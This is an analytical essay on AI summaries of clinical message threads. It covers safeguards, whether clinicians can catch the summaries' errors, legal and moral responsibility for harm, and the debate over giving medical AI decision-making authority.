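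The time required is manageable if only some threads need a full reading. Suppose the prescriber has twenty threads of this length in a morning and four require a dose change. Reading both the summary and the full thread takes four and a half minutes, so those four take 18 minutes. She reads only the summaries of the other sixteen, which take half a minute each, or 8 minutes. The total is 26 minutes instead of the 80 she would need to read every thread in full, but the clinic has to keep those 26 minutes free for her.

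### How much of this anyone has tested

| Safeguard | Best evidence | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Cues about which advice to doubt | Randomised trial, 72 physicians, written cases | Reasoning scores 7.6 points higher |
| Alerts about the clinician's own decisions | Randomised trial, 9,691 patients | Better notes and plans, no clear change in treatment failure |
| AI takes the history, physician decides later | Simulation, 60 scenarios | Better overall quality than human intake under the same rules, but edits rarely improved the diagnosis |
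| Live supervisor with stop criteria | 100 patients, no comparison group | No conversation stopped |
| Marked gaps, charts beside text, fixed escalation | 24 cases, three physicians | Few edits, no time saved |
| Evidence log with a confidence flag | 546 past admissions | 67 of 71 wrong diagnoses flagged |

None of the studies described here directly tested source links, kept attribution, required edits, named owners, protected time or planted errors in message summaries, so these remain recommendations. Some take little effort and have little downside, such as keeping the daughter's name beside the weight she reported, and a clinic needn't wait for a trial to adopt them. The case for required edits is the weakest, because the evidence on edits and forced clicks suggests that people comply without thinking.

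The safeguards make the third premise, that a clinician can catch the errors that matter, much more plausible. If a summary includes the line "no result in record", she can see the omission, and a link to the source lets her check a doubtful claim in a few seconds.

It remains uncertain whether she does catch them. The warning cues modestly improved physicians' reasoning on written cases with planted errors. In Kenya, clinicians often failed to act fully on good warnings, even when the software displayed them on screen and required a click. If people respond that weakly to an explicit alert, a clinic shouldn't expect a row of links to change their habits without coaching, time and a way to measure the result.

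The premise is therefore reasonable when the clinician knows a decision is risky and has the messages, the time to read them and a list of what she needs to know. The prescriber who changes the diuretic under the six safeguards meets those conditions. The premise is still doubtful for the sixteen threads she knows only through summaries. Their safety depends mostly on the fixed lines and the escalation rule, which work even when she is tired, and on how rarely the tool leaves out something that neither covers.

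## Who is responsible when advice leads to harm

A prescriber who handles twenty threads in a morning may have read only the summaries of sixteen. If one summary leaves out something important and the patient ends up back in hospital, the prescriber seems to be responsible under the argument's fourth premise, which holds that whoever can check the advice and makes the decision is rightly answerable for it. Whether that is fair to her depends on what she could have checked and what kind of responsibility people mean.

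### Blame, accountability and liability

Moral responsibility for harm depends on whether someone deserves blame. Professional accountability is a doctor's duty to explain their conduct to a body that can restrict or end their career, such as the General Medical Council (GMC) in the UK or a state medical board in the US. Liability concerns only compensation for the patient.

Legal liability, professional discipline and moral blame often apply separately. A hospital usually has to pay for a negligent mistake by a doctor it employs, even if its managers did nothing wrong. A doctor who falsifies a record can lose her licence even if the false entry harmed nobody. If a prescriber carelessly orders the wrong dose and a pharmacist stops the order in time, the prescriber owes no compensation but still deserves some blame.

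Agyei (2026), in *Beyond the algorithm*, separates liability from professional accountability, and both from organisational governance and regulatory oversight. Agyei uses the term "accountability vacuum" for cases where no one has the job of choosing, testing, monitoring or correcting a clinical AI system. This can happen even where the law on compensation is clear.

### A clinician with 40 seconds

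Philosophers usually set two conditions for blame, and both go back to Aristotle. The first is control, meaning the person could have acted differently. The second is knowledge, meaning she knew what she was doing and what might follow. Ignorance excuses her only if she isn't to blame for being ignorant.

Suppose a prescriber has four minutes for the invented thread and can open every message. She reads the summary, skips message 9 and raises the diuretic without learning that the potassium result is pending. It is fair to blame her. She had control, because she could have opened the message or waited. She was unaware of the pending result only because she didn't look, and any prescriber should know that potassium matters with this drug.

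If the clinician instead has 40 seconds and a screen that shows only the summary, she can read it in 30 seconds but can't open the messages in the remaining ten. She therefore has no way to find out about the potassium result.

The prescriber still has some control because she can refuse to sign. She should refuse if the patient can safely wait until someone reads the thread, and she is partly to blame if she signs anyway, since she knows she hasn't checked. But a patient who is breathless at night may need a decision that day, and refusing every such request would halt the clinic's work. The clinic has given her a duty she can't carry out, because it tells her to check the output without giving her the time or the messages she needs to do so.

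The fourth premise covers only people who can check the advice, and the clinician in this example can't. The example therefore doesn't refute the premise, but the argument doesn't show that responsibility stays with this clinician. A clinic that requires staff to review all AI output, but doesn't give them the time or access to check it, is holding them responsible without meeting the premise's condition.

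Forty seconds per thread is a plausible figure. At that rate, twenty threads take just over 13 minutes. Under the safeguards described earlier, reading four threads in full and sixteen summaries took 26 minutes, so a manager who halved that time would leave about forty seconds per thread.

### Crumple zones and liability sinks

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that the nearest human operator in a highly automated system can absorb the blame for a failure, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. One of her cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after ice blocked its speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected and the pilots lost control. Public accounts focused on the pilots' errors, although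 automation had shaped the situation and left them with little practice in flying the aircraft by hand at that height.

The "liability sink" applies a similar idea to compensation. In *Avoiding the AI ‘Off-Switch’*, Lawton, Porter and Habli (2025) compare the clinician to a heat sink, which draws heat away from other parts of a machine. When a company makes a clinician the final check on its tool, the clinician may draw liability away from the people who designed, bought and installed it, even if their choices contributed to the harm.

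Lawton and colleagues asked NHS clinicians in diabetes and obstetrics to hold mock consultations with actors. The clinicians used different versions of a simulated AI tool, ranging from one that only displayed information to one that talked to the patient beforehand. When asked who would be liable for a bad outcome, they widely agreed that the clinician would be, and several answered "me". Lawton and colleagues consider this broadly correct under current UK law. They contrast it with an Alan Turing Institute survey in which only 30% of clinicians clearly understood who was responsible when an AI system contributed to a wrong decision.

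The clinicians generally preferred the version that gave them relevant figures without a recommendation. Lawton and colleagues therefore advise that, until Parliament reforms product liability, health services use only tools that present information. Clinicians would then not have to justify rejecting a recommendation, but they would have little protection against a bad summary. A prescriber who relies on a summary that gives the patient's old diuretic dose is just as exposed to liability as one who follows a wrong recommendation.

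Both metaphors can also make clinicians look more innocent than they are. A prescriber who ignored the messages despite having time to read them is at least partly at fault. Lawton and colleagues propose that clinicians remain liable but share that liability with developers and the organisations that deploy the tools, an arrangement they call "clinician responsibility plus".

### Why a patient needs one person to answer

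Patients have good reason to resist dividing responsibility. If a clinician, a clinic, a hospital and a software company each answer for part of a decision, each may blame the others when a patient asks what went wrong. The patient would then have to work out how a product she never chose had affected her care. Phillips (2026), in *Doctors, Bots And The Buck*, points out that the tool's provider may also be insolvent or in another country. Holding the clinician responsible also gives her a reason to check the decision, and nobody else on the thread is better placed to stop a wrong order.

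This argument strongly supports naming one person who must explain the decision to the patient, help investigate it and make sure someone puts it right. It gives less support for blaming that person, and even less for making her pay compensation. A prescriber can truthfully tell the patient that she signed the order, that the summary gave an outdated dose and that the clinic had not given her access to the messages.

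The law can also let a patient claim from one party without making one clinician bear the cost. Employers commonly pay for their staff's negligence. In England, a patient can usually recover the full amount from any one of the parties liable for the same injury, and that party can then seek a contribution from the others. A hospital doctor in England may therefore have more reason to worry about losing her registration than her savings. One clinician in the mock consultations was unwilling to put their GMC registration "on the line" for the tool's statistics.

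### Many hands on one thread

Blame is hard to assign in large organisations because so many people contribute to an outcome that none of them seems to have had enough control or knowledge to be responsible for it. This is usually called the problem of many hands, a name given by the political theorist Dennis Thompson.

Suppose the general practice in the invented thread chose the summary tool and shares its output with the community nurse and the heart failure clinic. On the fifth day, the clinic doctor relies on the outdated furosemide dose in the flawed summary and orders 80 mg, which the patient is already taking. Two nights later, an ambulance takes her to hospital with fluid in her lungs.

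| Who | What they did | Control | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Community nurse | Read the summary, thought the dose looked old and said nothing | Could have told the clinic, but couldn't correct the summary or stop the order | Had seen message 7, but assumed the doctor had too |
| Doctor | Signed the order | Could have opened the thread, if she had access and time | Knew that summaries can be wrong, but had no sign that this one was |
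| Practice | Chose the tool and shared its summaries | Could have tested it first or chosen another | Could have learned from a test that the tool ignores dose changes in messages |
| Developer | Built the tool to take doses from the medication list | Could have corrected the fault for every customer | Could have foreseen the error, but knew nothing about this patient |

The nurse knew the most about the dose but had the least ability to change the tool. The people with the most control over the fault in it knew the least about the patient, so each can truthfully say that someone else could have prevented the harm.

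Several parties can be to blame for the same harm, and each is no less to blame because others are too. The nurse was wrong not to send a one-line message, whatever the developer did. The practice was wrong to share summaries it had never tested, even if a more careful doctor would have caught the error. A court can divide compensation between them, however, because the patient's loss is a definite sum.

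The doctor's share of the blame depends most on facts that are not in the table. If she had the thread on her screen and four minutes to read it, she is the person most clearly at fault. If she had 40 seconds and no access to the thread, she did about what the practice and the clinic had arranged for her to do, and most of the blame moves to them. Her signature on the order is the same in both cases, so it is poor evidence of who was at fault.

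### What gets lost at a handover

Distributed care adds a difficulty because responsibility has to move from person to person. On the third day, a doctor at the clinic asks for a blood sample. On the fourth, the nurse reports that the result is pending, and the doctor's shift ends. A colleague takes over on the fifth day and reads a summary that doesn't mention potassium. The colleague has taken over the patient but not the task of finding the result, because they don't know about the test.

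The first doctor may reasonably believe that the duty passed to her colleague with the thread. The colleague can't be blamed for neglecting a task she had no way of knowing about. If the clinic had told the first doctor that the tool would handle the handover, she also has an excuse, and the fault lies mainly with whoever decided that an untested summary could replace a conversation between colleagues.

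Naming one owner for the thread, as suggested among the safeguards, would settle who should chase the potassium result and whom the daughter should ring. It would not give the owner more time, access to the laboratory system or the power to correct the summary. Without these, the owner is easy to blame for failures they had little power to prevent, because the clinic has already recorded them as responsible.

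### A death after a "normal" report

Few courts have dealt with a patient harmed after software advised a clinician. The Supreme Court of Alabama did so in a 2023 decision (SC-2022-0847). Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*, reports that the software's developer escaped liability because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors. The opinion itself, available from Justia as *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation, et al*, is more complicated than this account.

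Joshua Sampson was 29 when he went to a clinic in Albertville, Alabama, in August 2015. His father had died of a congenital heart defect, and the family wanted to know whether they had inherited it. Clinic staff ran a set of tests designed by a company called HeartWise and sent the measurements to its office in Texas. HeartWise staff typed them into the company's software, which labelled each result normal or abnormal. The report classed the ultrasound measurements of his heart as normal, and no doctor at HeartWise reviewed it. His mother said that a nurse practitioner at the clinic in substance gave him a clean bill of health. He died that October of hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, an inherited thickening of the heart muscle.

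One of the clinic's doctors testified that he did not believe the ultrasound images had gone to HeartWise, and that nobody had interpreted them before Sampson died. A technician took the measurements, the company processed them, a doctor reviewed the report and a nurse practitioner explained it, but no doctor looked at the images at any step.

His widow sued HeartWise, the clinic and its two doctors. The licence did count in HeartWise's favour on her negligence claim. It gave the clinic the final say over patient care, and the court held that interpreting scans, diagnosing and referring to a specialist were the doctors' job. But the court had other reasons too:

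- She had not alleged that HeartWise entered data wrongly or used inaccurate protocols, which the court treated as its own responsibilities.
- Her experts did not testify that the programme was negligently designed. Her cardiologist said it suited people in their fifties, and criticised the clinic for using it on a man of 29.
- The errors she described were errors of medical care. Alabama's malpractice statute governs such claims, and she had conceded that it did not apply to HeartWise.

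The court let her fraud claim against HeartWise continue because there was enough evidence that Sampson had relied on the company's website. It also revived her negligence claims against the clinic and the doctors, because the clinic and doctors had never asked the lower court to dismiss those claims. The court sent the surviving claims back to the lower court without deciding who was responsible for his death.

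The case offers developers less protection than Bettelheim's short account suggests. The software applied fixed protocols and wrote no summaries, but the court accepted that a material mistake in its report could foreseeably injure a patient. An outdated dose in a tool's report is arguably the kind of mistake for which the developer could still be liable, whatever the licence says about final decisions. A patient would still have to allege that mistake and find an expert to support her claim.

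### Following wrong advice and rejecting right advice

English law has even fewer precedents. Medical Protection, a not-for-profit organisation that supports doctors facing claims, published a paper in 2026 calling for reform. Phillips reports its argument that doctors may face an allegation of negligence if they reject correct AI advice and the patient comes to harm. If they follow wrong advice, they may become the obvious target for a claim, despite having little control over how the system reached it.

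A doctor can go wrong by following an AI tool's advice or by ignoring it, just as she can with a specialist's opinion. Unlike the tool, though, the specialist can explain the opinion to her, has a professional duty to the patient, and can also be sued. The tool's advice also stays in the record, where the patient's lawyer can find it.

Under the Bolam test in England, a doctor is generally not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion would support what she did. Such a body has little settled practice to draw on when the advice comes from an AI. Phillips expects that guidance from professional bodies will influence what courts require of a reasonable doctor, and that courts could also ask what a reasonable hospital would have done before buying the tool. This flexibility is useful because courts can divide fault among everyone who contributed to the harm, but it also means that a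 doctor can't know in advance what a court will expect of her.

Experiments with members of the public suggest how juries might react. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer asked 2,000 US adults to judge a doctor whose treatment had harmed a patient. An AI system had recommended either standard or non-standard care, and the doctor had either accepted or rejected the advice. Participants judged doctors who accepted advice to give standard care less harshly than those who rejected it. However, the doctors who rejected this advice also departed from standard care, so the result can't show how much of the criticism was for ignoring the AI. When the advice was to give non-standard care, participants did not similarly favor doctors who rejected it.

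A later experiment by Bernstein and colleagues, *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025), avoids that problem. Participants read about a radiologist who had missed an abnormality on a scan. They were more likely to side with the patient if an AI system had flagged the abnormality than if the system had missed it too. Telling participants about the system's error rates made them more lenient toward the radiologist. Participants read only short descriptions, without lawyers, witnesses or a group discussion, so real verdicts could differ.

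The two experiments suggest that rejecting advice that turns out to be right looks especially bad, which gives a cautious doctor a reason to go along with every warning. At Penda Health, most of the red alerts that experts reviewed were appropriate, so more compliance there might have helped patients. With a tool that often raises false alarms, going along with every warning would lead to unnecessary tests and treatment. A summary that omits the potassium result creates no such pressure because it gives the doctor no advice to reject, but the doctor may still be judged for missing a result that was in the record.

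### What physicians fear

In *It's still 100% on me*, Mansi, Kim and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 US physicians about a mock tool that recommended drugs and doses. The physicians imagined treating a patient in a large hospital and explained what they would do with each part of the screen. The title comes from a physician who said that documenting a specialist's view would make prescribing more comfortable, since liability remained with the prescriber.

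Many of the physicians' worries were about what the tool would record. Physicians already have to click through some drug safety warnings, and they understand that the click documents their acceptance of the risk. They didn't know whether opening an AI recommendation would count in the same way, or how a court would treat it. One physician wanted to correct the tool's advice for certain patients but hesitated because the correction might become evidence in a lawsuit.

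Another physician asked whether noticing an error created a duty to warn every other user, and did not want to be liable for missing the system's mistakes. That physician would email the medical director instead of using the tool's feedback button. If others do the same, the developer may not get the reports it needs to fix the fault, and colleagues will keep seeing it. Holding clinicians solely responsible can therefore make a tool less safe, even if it makes them more careful with their own patients.

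The audit logs recommended earlier have the same drawback. A log showing that the prescriber never opened message 9 would also help a lawyer suing her. Clinics still need these logs, but they should also record how much time and access she had.

Mansi and colleagues recruited physicians partly through personal contacts and asked them to react to non-functional screens, so the study shows what some physicians expect, and they may be wrong about the law. One physician had testified in a case where a doctor consulted a colleague, departed from the guidelines and was held liable. That physician expected courts to treat AI advice the same way. Several of the remedies the physicians wanted would also help with the heart failure thread, including showing the hospital's own policy beside the advice and naming someone to call.

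### Product liability in England and the EU

A patient who sues for negligence has to show that someone fell below a reasonable standard. A product liability claim is usually easier, because a producer can be liable for a defective product without having been careless. In England, these claims fall under the Consumer Protection Act 1987. Phillips reports that courts have held software not to be a "product" under the act, though the position isn't completely settled. A task force of UK legal experts believes the act covers AI built into a physical product, such as a smart fridge, but essentially not AI supplied on its own. On that view, a patient harmed by a summary tool could not rely on the act.

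The EU's new Product Liability Directive, Directive 2024/2853, expressly covers software and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Under the directive, a court can order a company to disclose evidence. If the technology makes it excessively difficult to prove that a product was defective or that the defect caused harm, the court can presume either one once the patient has shown that it is likely.

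Two of its rules affect advisory tools. A company's liability to the patient doesn't shrink because someone else, such as a clinician who missed the error, also contributed to the harm. It also can't use a contract to exclude its liability to an injured person. A licence that leaves final decisions to the doctor would therefore not protect a developer in the EU from a claim by a patient harmed by a defective tool.

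The patient still has to show that the tool was defective, and courts will have to decide what that means for a summary. A developer could argue that its instructions told clinicians to read the messages. But the directive also requires courts to consider how people can reasonably be expected to use a product. After the experiments on clinicians' review, a developer would find it hard to argue that it couldn't have foreseen that a busy doctor might rely on the summary. Lawton and colleagues note that these rules won't apply in England because the UK has left the EU. The Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, plans to review the English rules.

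### Who wants whom to pay

In the US, the American Medical Association (AMA) published a brief on 29 October 2026 proposing separate responsibilities for physicians, AI developers and the organisations that deploy the tools. Vaidya (2026) reports in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* that the AMA thinks doctors should not have to be the last barrier protecting patients from these tools, because doctors don't control much of how they are built and used. Bruce (2026) adds in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* that the AMA also objects to vendors' indemnification clauses, contract terms that can shift the cost of a claim from one party to another.

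In November the AMA went further and called for state and federal laws to protect physicians from liability when an AI product they used as intended injures a patient. As Bettelheim reports, it also wants AI companies to carry adequate insurance and disclose their products' limitations. If an organisation requires the use of a particular product, the AMA would hold that organisation or the vendor responsible for harmful errors.

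One of the AMA's examples closely resembles the invented thread. A system makes a plausible recommendation from incomplete laboratory results or an outdated diagnosis, and the physician can't verify the information behind it. Protecting her is consistent with the conditions for blame, since she lacked knowledge and had no way to get it. Holding organisations responsible for tools they impose is also consistent with them, because the organisations had control.

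The scope of the protection depends on how the words "as intended" are read. Nearly every advisory tool is intended for a clinician who reviews its output, so under a strict reading, a doctor who acted on the summary alone would lose the protection in the very cases that worry physicians. A loose reading would protect even a doctor who had the whole thread open and didn't bother to read it. A law could avoid both results by making protection depend on whether the doctor had a realistic opportunity to check.

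The interested parties tend to propose that others carry more of the burden. The AMA represents physicians, and Medical Protection, whose parent society's foundation paid for the research by Lawton and colleagues, supports doctors facing claims. According to Bettelheim, hospitals generally want developers and vendors to be responsible for monitoring the tools, while the device makers' trade group opposes monitoring rules that add burdens regardless of a product's risk. Their arguments may still be right, but patients would do badly under a law that protected physicians without requiring companies to insure.

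### Insurance that stops at AI

Compensation also depends on whether the liable party can pay, and some US insurers have begun to exclude claims involving AI. National Law Review describes standard clauses, published in January 2026, that let insurers exclude injuries arising from generative AI from general business policies. Those policies already exclude professional services, so the clauses change little for an ordinary malpractice claim. An exclusion from Hamilton Select Insurance matters more because it applies to professional liability and rules out coverage for any claim that in any way involves the insured's use of generative AI. Berkley's exclusion extends to the use of AI by anyone.

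Under an exclusion like Hamilton's, a doctor who reads an AI summary before choosing a dose could lose her cover for any claim that involved the summary in some way, even if the summary was accurate. She might argue that such a broad clause is ambiguous, because courts tend to interpret ambiguous clauses against the insurer. Holding her responsible would do little for the patient if her policy paid nothing and she couldn't afford the damages herself.

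National Law Review also considers an AI scribe that invents a critical note, which the physician fails to catch before a fatal misdiagnosis. Her professional liability insurance should cover the claim unless it excludes AI, because missing the error is ordinary malpractice. Coverage is less clear if the false note triggered a prescription with no human involved. An organisation therefore has a financial reason to require a clinician's signature, whether or not the clinician has time to check anything. The software vendor may have its own insurance, but its contract may limit how much anyone can recover.

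### Working conditions that make responsibility fair

The fourth premise is sound as long as people take its condition seriously. A clinician who can check the advice and makes the decision is rightly answerable for it, and she deserves blame if she carelessly gets it wrong. For "can check" to be true of the prescriber in the thread, her working conditions have to meet several requirements:

- She can open the messages and the laboratory results from the place where she makes the decision.
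- She has enough time to read what the decision requires, which for a change of dose means the whole thread.
- She knows the tool's common faults, for example that it takes doses from the medication list and ignores newer messages.
- She can postpone the decision or refuse to sign, without a penalty and with someone available to look after the patient.

The clinic and the developer control most of these requirements. Lawton and colleagues, for instance, want companies to tell clinicians what a tool is for, where it has been tested and what its training data lacked. If a requirement is not met, part of the blame moves to whoever could have met it. A clinician who knows about the failure should still report it, and she carries some blame if she stays silent for months.

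A prescriber with 26 protected minutes and full access meets these requirements for the four threads in which she changes a dose, and responsibility for those properly stays with her. For the other sixteen, she follows the clinic's policy that reading the summaries is enough, which it probably adopted for good reasons. If a summary omits a patient's breathlessness and nothing else on the screen indicates it, the people who adopted the policy and those who built the tool should answer for the omission. She should still have to explain what she did, but a regulator investigating her should first ask for her schedule that morning and a copy of what was on her screen.

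## Whether AI should sometimes have authority of its own

If a clinic's prescriber has time to read only four of her twenty threads, the clinic could give her more time or let software decide what happens in some of the other sixteen. The experiments on clinicians' review make the second option easier to defend, because if she misses most of the tool's errors, her approval takes time and protects patients less than people assume.

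In *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, a viewpoint article published in *JAMA* in August, Emanuel, Baker-Butler and colleagues (2026) make the general case for giving AI authority to decide. They argue that AI alone will probably do better at the cognitive tasks of medicine than physicians alone or physicians with AI. They reject the position of the American Medical Association and the American College of Physicians that AI should only support doctors. They also disagree with Robert Wachter, head of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, who expects the best care to come from physicians with AI and calls AI-only care medicine's "economy class".

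Two of the four authors have a commercial interest in the answer. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) reports that Neal Khosla is chief executive of Curai Health and that Vinod Khosla has investments in Curai, OpenAI and other AI ventures. TecnoAndroid's *IA autonoma in medicina* reports that Curai treats patients online with AI and keeps a medical team for prescriptions and complicated cases. Curai could therefore need fewer doctors if regulators accepted the argument. Ezekiel Emanuel, a bioethicist at the University of Pennsylvania, had dismissed Vinod Khosla's forecasts for years before changing his mind. Prasad, in *JAMA essay argues that AI will be better than docs*, answers critics of these interests by pointing out that most *JAMA* essays come from people who profit from what they recommend, which is a good reason to check the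 evidence in all such essays, including this one.

### The argument for AI that decides

The case has four steps, the last of which is mostly implicit:

- AI already matches or beats physicians at gathering information from patients, diagnosing, choosing tests, recommending treatment and managing chronic disease.
- The gap will widen, because AI is improving and physicians lose skill as they rely on it.
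- Once AI alone is consistently better than people alone, it is also better than people and AI together.
- Patients should get whichever arrangement performs best.

Emanuel and colleagues conclude that autonomous AI will probably be ready for some medical workflows, "maybe many", by 2030. They call the prospect "unsettling".

The argument that an AI should have authority because it performs better closely resembles Raz's normal justification thesis, and Darwall's objection to that thesis applies here too. Being correct more often than a prescriber doesn't give a program the right to decide for her patient, and somebody who has that right would have to delegate it.

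### How AI alone compares with physicians

The evidence that AI beats unaided physicians on written and simulated cases is now substantial. *AI alone may outperform your care team by 2030* (Medical Economics and Physicians Practice, 2026) describes several of the studies that Emanuel and colleagues cite. *Will AI diagnose your next disease?* (Hindustan Times) reports on a 2026 *Science* study of OpenAI's o1-preview, and *AI is neither poison nor panacea for doctors* (Hindustan Times) reports on a 2026 *Nature* study of MIRA, an autonomous system.

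| System | Test | AI | Physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMIE (Google) | Favourable ratings for history-taking in 159 simulated consultations | 85% | 50% |
| o3 (OpenAI) | Correct diagnosis listed first in complex cases | 60% of 377 | 15.9% of 302 |
| o1-preview (OpenAI) | Exact or very close diagnosis in 76 real emergency cases | 67% | 55% and 50% |
| MIRA | Diagnostic accuracy in 311 cases with simulated records | 87.8% | 78.1% |
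| Cedars-Sinai's system | Optimal treatment advice in 461 real cases | 77.1% | 67.1% |

Some of these gaps are less impressive than they look. In the emergency study, the gap of 12 percentage points amounts to about nine patients, and only two doctors took the test. In another study that Emanuel and colleagues cite, a Microsoft system correctly diagnosed difficult cases about four times as often as physicians did, but the physicians had to work without colleagues, textbooks or the internet.

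The Cedars-Sinai result is more valuable because it comes from real patients. Sensible Medicine's *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Medicine* criticises what appears to be the same study. The study covered simple complaints in virtual urgent care, the judges were not blinded, and the AI's confidence was too low to recommend anything in 21% of cases. A system that withholds a recommendation when its confidence is low is safer than one that always answers, but someone still has to see those patients.

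A small 2023 randomised trial of insulin dosing may be the most persuasive study for a message thread. Patients with type 2 diabetes who adjusted their dose with a voice-based AI reached the right dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days for patients whose physicians adjusted it. The AI had a narrow task and a numerical target, and it was tested with real patients. Much of its advantage probably came from being available every day.

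However, Medical Economics notes that physicians matched or beat AI in a few studies since 2024, including in diagnosing an intermittent irregular heart rhythm and in cases with atypical features.

### Whether adding a physician makes the result worse

The boldest claim in the argument, and one that directly concerns clinical review, is that physicians worsen the results of an AI that performs better than they do. It first drew wide attention with a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, in which GPT-4 alone outscored physicians who could consult it. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so the trial is mainly of historical interest.

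A 2024 meta-analysis pooled 106 experiments, at least 20 of them in medicine. Combining people with AI improved the results when people were better at the task, but when AI was better, adding a person made the results worse than AI alone. A 2025 review of 52 clinical studies found that physicians with AI did not outperform AI alone.

The review of clinical studies supports a weaker conclusion than the one Emanuel and colleagues draw from it. A finding that clinicians working with AI don't outperform AI alone doesn't establish that AI alone is better. In what seems to be an account of the same review, Hindustan Times reports that clinicians with AI did seven percentage points better than clinicians alone, though fewer than half the teams beat both the clinician and the AI working separately. A clinic choosing between a doctor with AI and a doctor without it would reasonably choose the doctor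 with AI. Many of the newest headline results, including those for o1-preview and MIRA, compare AI with physicians and don't show how physicians using the same AI would have done.

*Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026), a BMJ article, accepts that AI alone can outperform people with access to it on complex reasoning tasks, but adds that such tests don't capture the breadth or depth of clinical practice.

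A little algebra shows why review could start to do harm as a tool improves. Let p be the share of outputs that are right, d the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer corrects, and f the share of right outputs that she changes for the worse. Review fixes (1 − p) × d of all outputs and spoils p × f, so it raises accuracy only if

d / f > p / (1 − p).

If the tool is right 70% of the time, a clinician's review helps only if she is at least 2.3 times as likely to correct a wrong output as to spoil a right one. If the tool is right 98% of the time, she has to be 49 times as likely. Suppose she catches 35% of errors, about the highest rate for any single error in the simulation with twenty physicians. Her review then helps if she spoils up to 15% of the weaker tool's right outputs, but with the better tool it helps only if she spoils fewer than 0.7%.

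People may well exceed that limit. Emanuel and colleagues point to algorithm aversion, the tendency to override an algorithm's advice even after learning that it is more accurate. About 75% of studies have found it, and it is strongest among experts. Google's test of physician oversight fits this pattern, since the physicians' edits worsened the AI's diagnoses more often than they improved them, although they did remove details the AI had made up. A reviewer can therefore improve one part of the work and harm another, which is a reason to tell reviewers what to check rather than remove them.

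Chess is a popular comparison. A computer beat the world champion in 1997, and by 2017 computers alone had surpassed the best teams of people and computers. But a chess program has complete information about the position, whereas the heart failure clinic doesn't know whether the patient's scales are accurate.

### Loss of skill

Emanuel and colleagues expect physicians to get worse as AI gets better. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy. In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues reported in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* on four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight possible growths on the screen. In examinations done without the AI, the share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% before the centres introduced AI to 22.4% afterwards.

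The study was observational, so a change in the patients or the workload could explain some of the drop. Spotting a growth on a moving image is also a different skill from reading a message thread. The later evidence on text is much more limited. One of the Dutch general practitioners feared such a loss from AI-written summaries, but that study did not measure it.

If the effect does extend to messages, it weakens both the clinician's review and the clinic's fallback. A prescriber who rarely reads a whole thread may forget to look for a potassium result after a change in diuretic, so she catches fewer errors even when she has the time and access to check. When the software fails or the vendor withdraws a model, she has to read all twenty threads herself, with less practice than she had before the clinic bought the tool.

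This makes loss of skill an awkward reason for giving AI authority. It widens the gap between AI and physicians partly by making physicians worse, which doesn't help patients who still need one. Suppose a tool is right 80% of the time and unaided doctors slip from 78% to 72%. The tool's lead grows from two points to eight, although the tool hasn't improved. Delegating more decisions would presumably speed up the loss of skill, and the clinic would depend more on the software never failing.

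Physicians Practice advises clinics to decide which skills staff should keep practising without software, and to set aside time for that practice. Staff at the heart failure clinic could, for example, read a few message threads each week without a summary. This would also give the clinic a baseline for checking the tool's summaries.

### What the critics say

Much of the evidence for AI working alone comes from studies that gave it facts a person had already gathered. The emergency cases in the *Science* study came with a nurse's triage notes, so someone had already measured the vital signs, taken a first history and chosen what to write down. Narang (2026) adds that such text-based tasks leave out what clinicians see and hear. In the invented thread, the community nurse could look for swollen ankles and listen to the patient's lungs, while a model would have only the messages, which describe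 an elderly woman who is breathless and blames her nerves.

AMIE gathers the history itself, which partly answers this objection, but in the simulations it questioned people acting as patients, and real patients may be harder to question. TecnoAndroid reports that John Whyte, the AMA's chief executive, cites a February 2026 study in *Nature* in which most patients could not communicate with language models well enough to benefit from the models' abilities. Emanuel responds that ChatGPT is less than four years old and that the forecast concerns the next four years. That is a fair answer to anyone who thinks the technology has stalled, but it doesn't show that better answers to test cases will lead to better care.

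In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, Ranji argues that decades of work on improving the quality of care have taught hospitals that doing better on measurable steps doesn't always help patients. He cites the Kenyan trial of AI Consult, in which the tool improved documentation but did not reduce treatment failure. The trial compared clinicians with and without AI, so it isn't evidence against AI alone in particular, but it does show that documentation can improve without patients' health improving. Ranji wants real-world comparisons that measure outcomes, safety and patients' experience before AI replaces clinicians, and he seems clearly right about this.

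A high average can also conceal rare, grave errors. The condition for useful review given above treats every error as equally bad, but a missed case of ketoacidosis in a child is far worse than an unnecessary blood test. If H is the harm that the reviewer prevents by correcting a wrong output and h is the harm that she causes by spoiling a right one, review helps if

d / f > p / (1 − p) × h / H.

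Suppose H is fifty times h. With a tool that is right 98% of the time, the reviewer then has to be only about as likely to correct an error as to spoil a right answer, rather than 49 times as likely. Much of the dispute between Emanuel and his critics therefore depends on which errors the reviewer catches. She is worth having even with a very accurate tool if she catches the dangerous ones, but perhaps not if she catches misspellings and misses ketoacidosis.

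Critics also point out that a correct diagnosis doesn't determine what to do. Rajiva Gupta, an Indian physician, writes in Hindustan Times that automating diagnosis doesn't settle whether a treatment is affordable, tolerable or wanted. The patient in the thread may hate the higher dose of diuretic because it keeps her near a toilet all day, and may prefer some breathlessness to another hospital stay. Someone should ask her, but it isn't obvious that this has to be a physician. Prasad suggests that Emanuel and colleagues could pair AI with a nurse chosen for bedside manner who visits at home, and the community nurse in the thread already does something close to that.

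Gupta adds that India should avoid AI-only care for people who can't afford a doctor. This worry is serious if AI would replace doctors whom poorer patients now see, but less serious where the alternative is no care at all.

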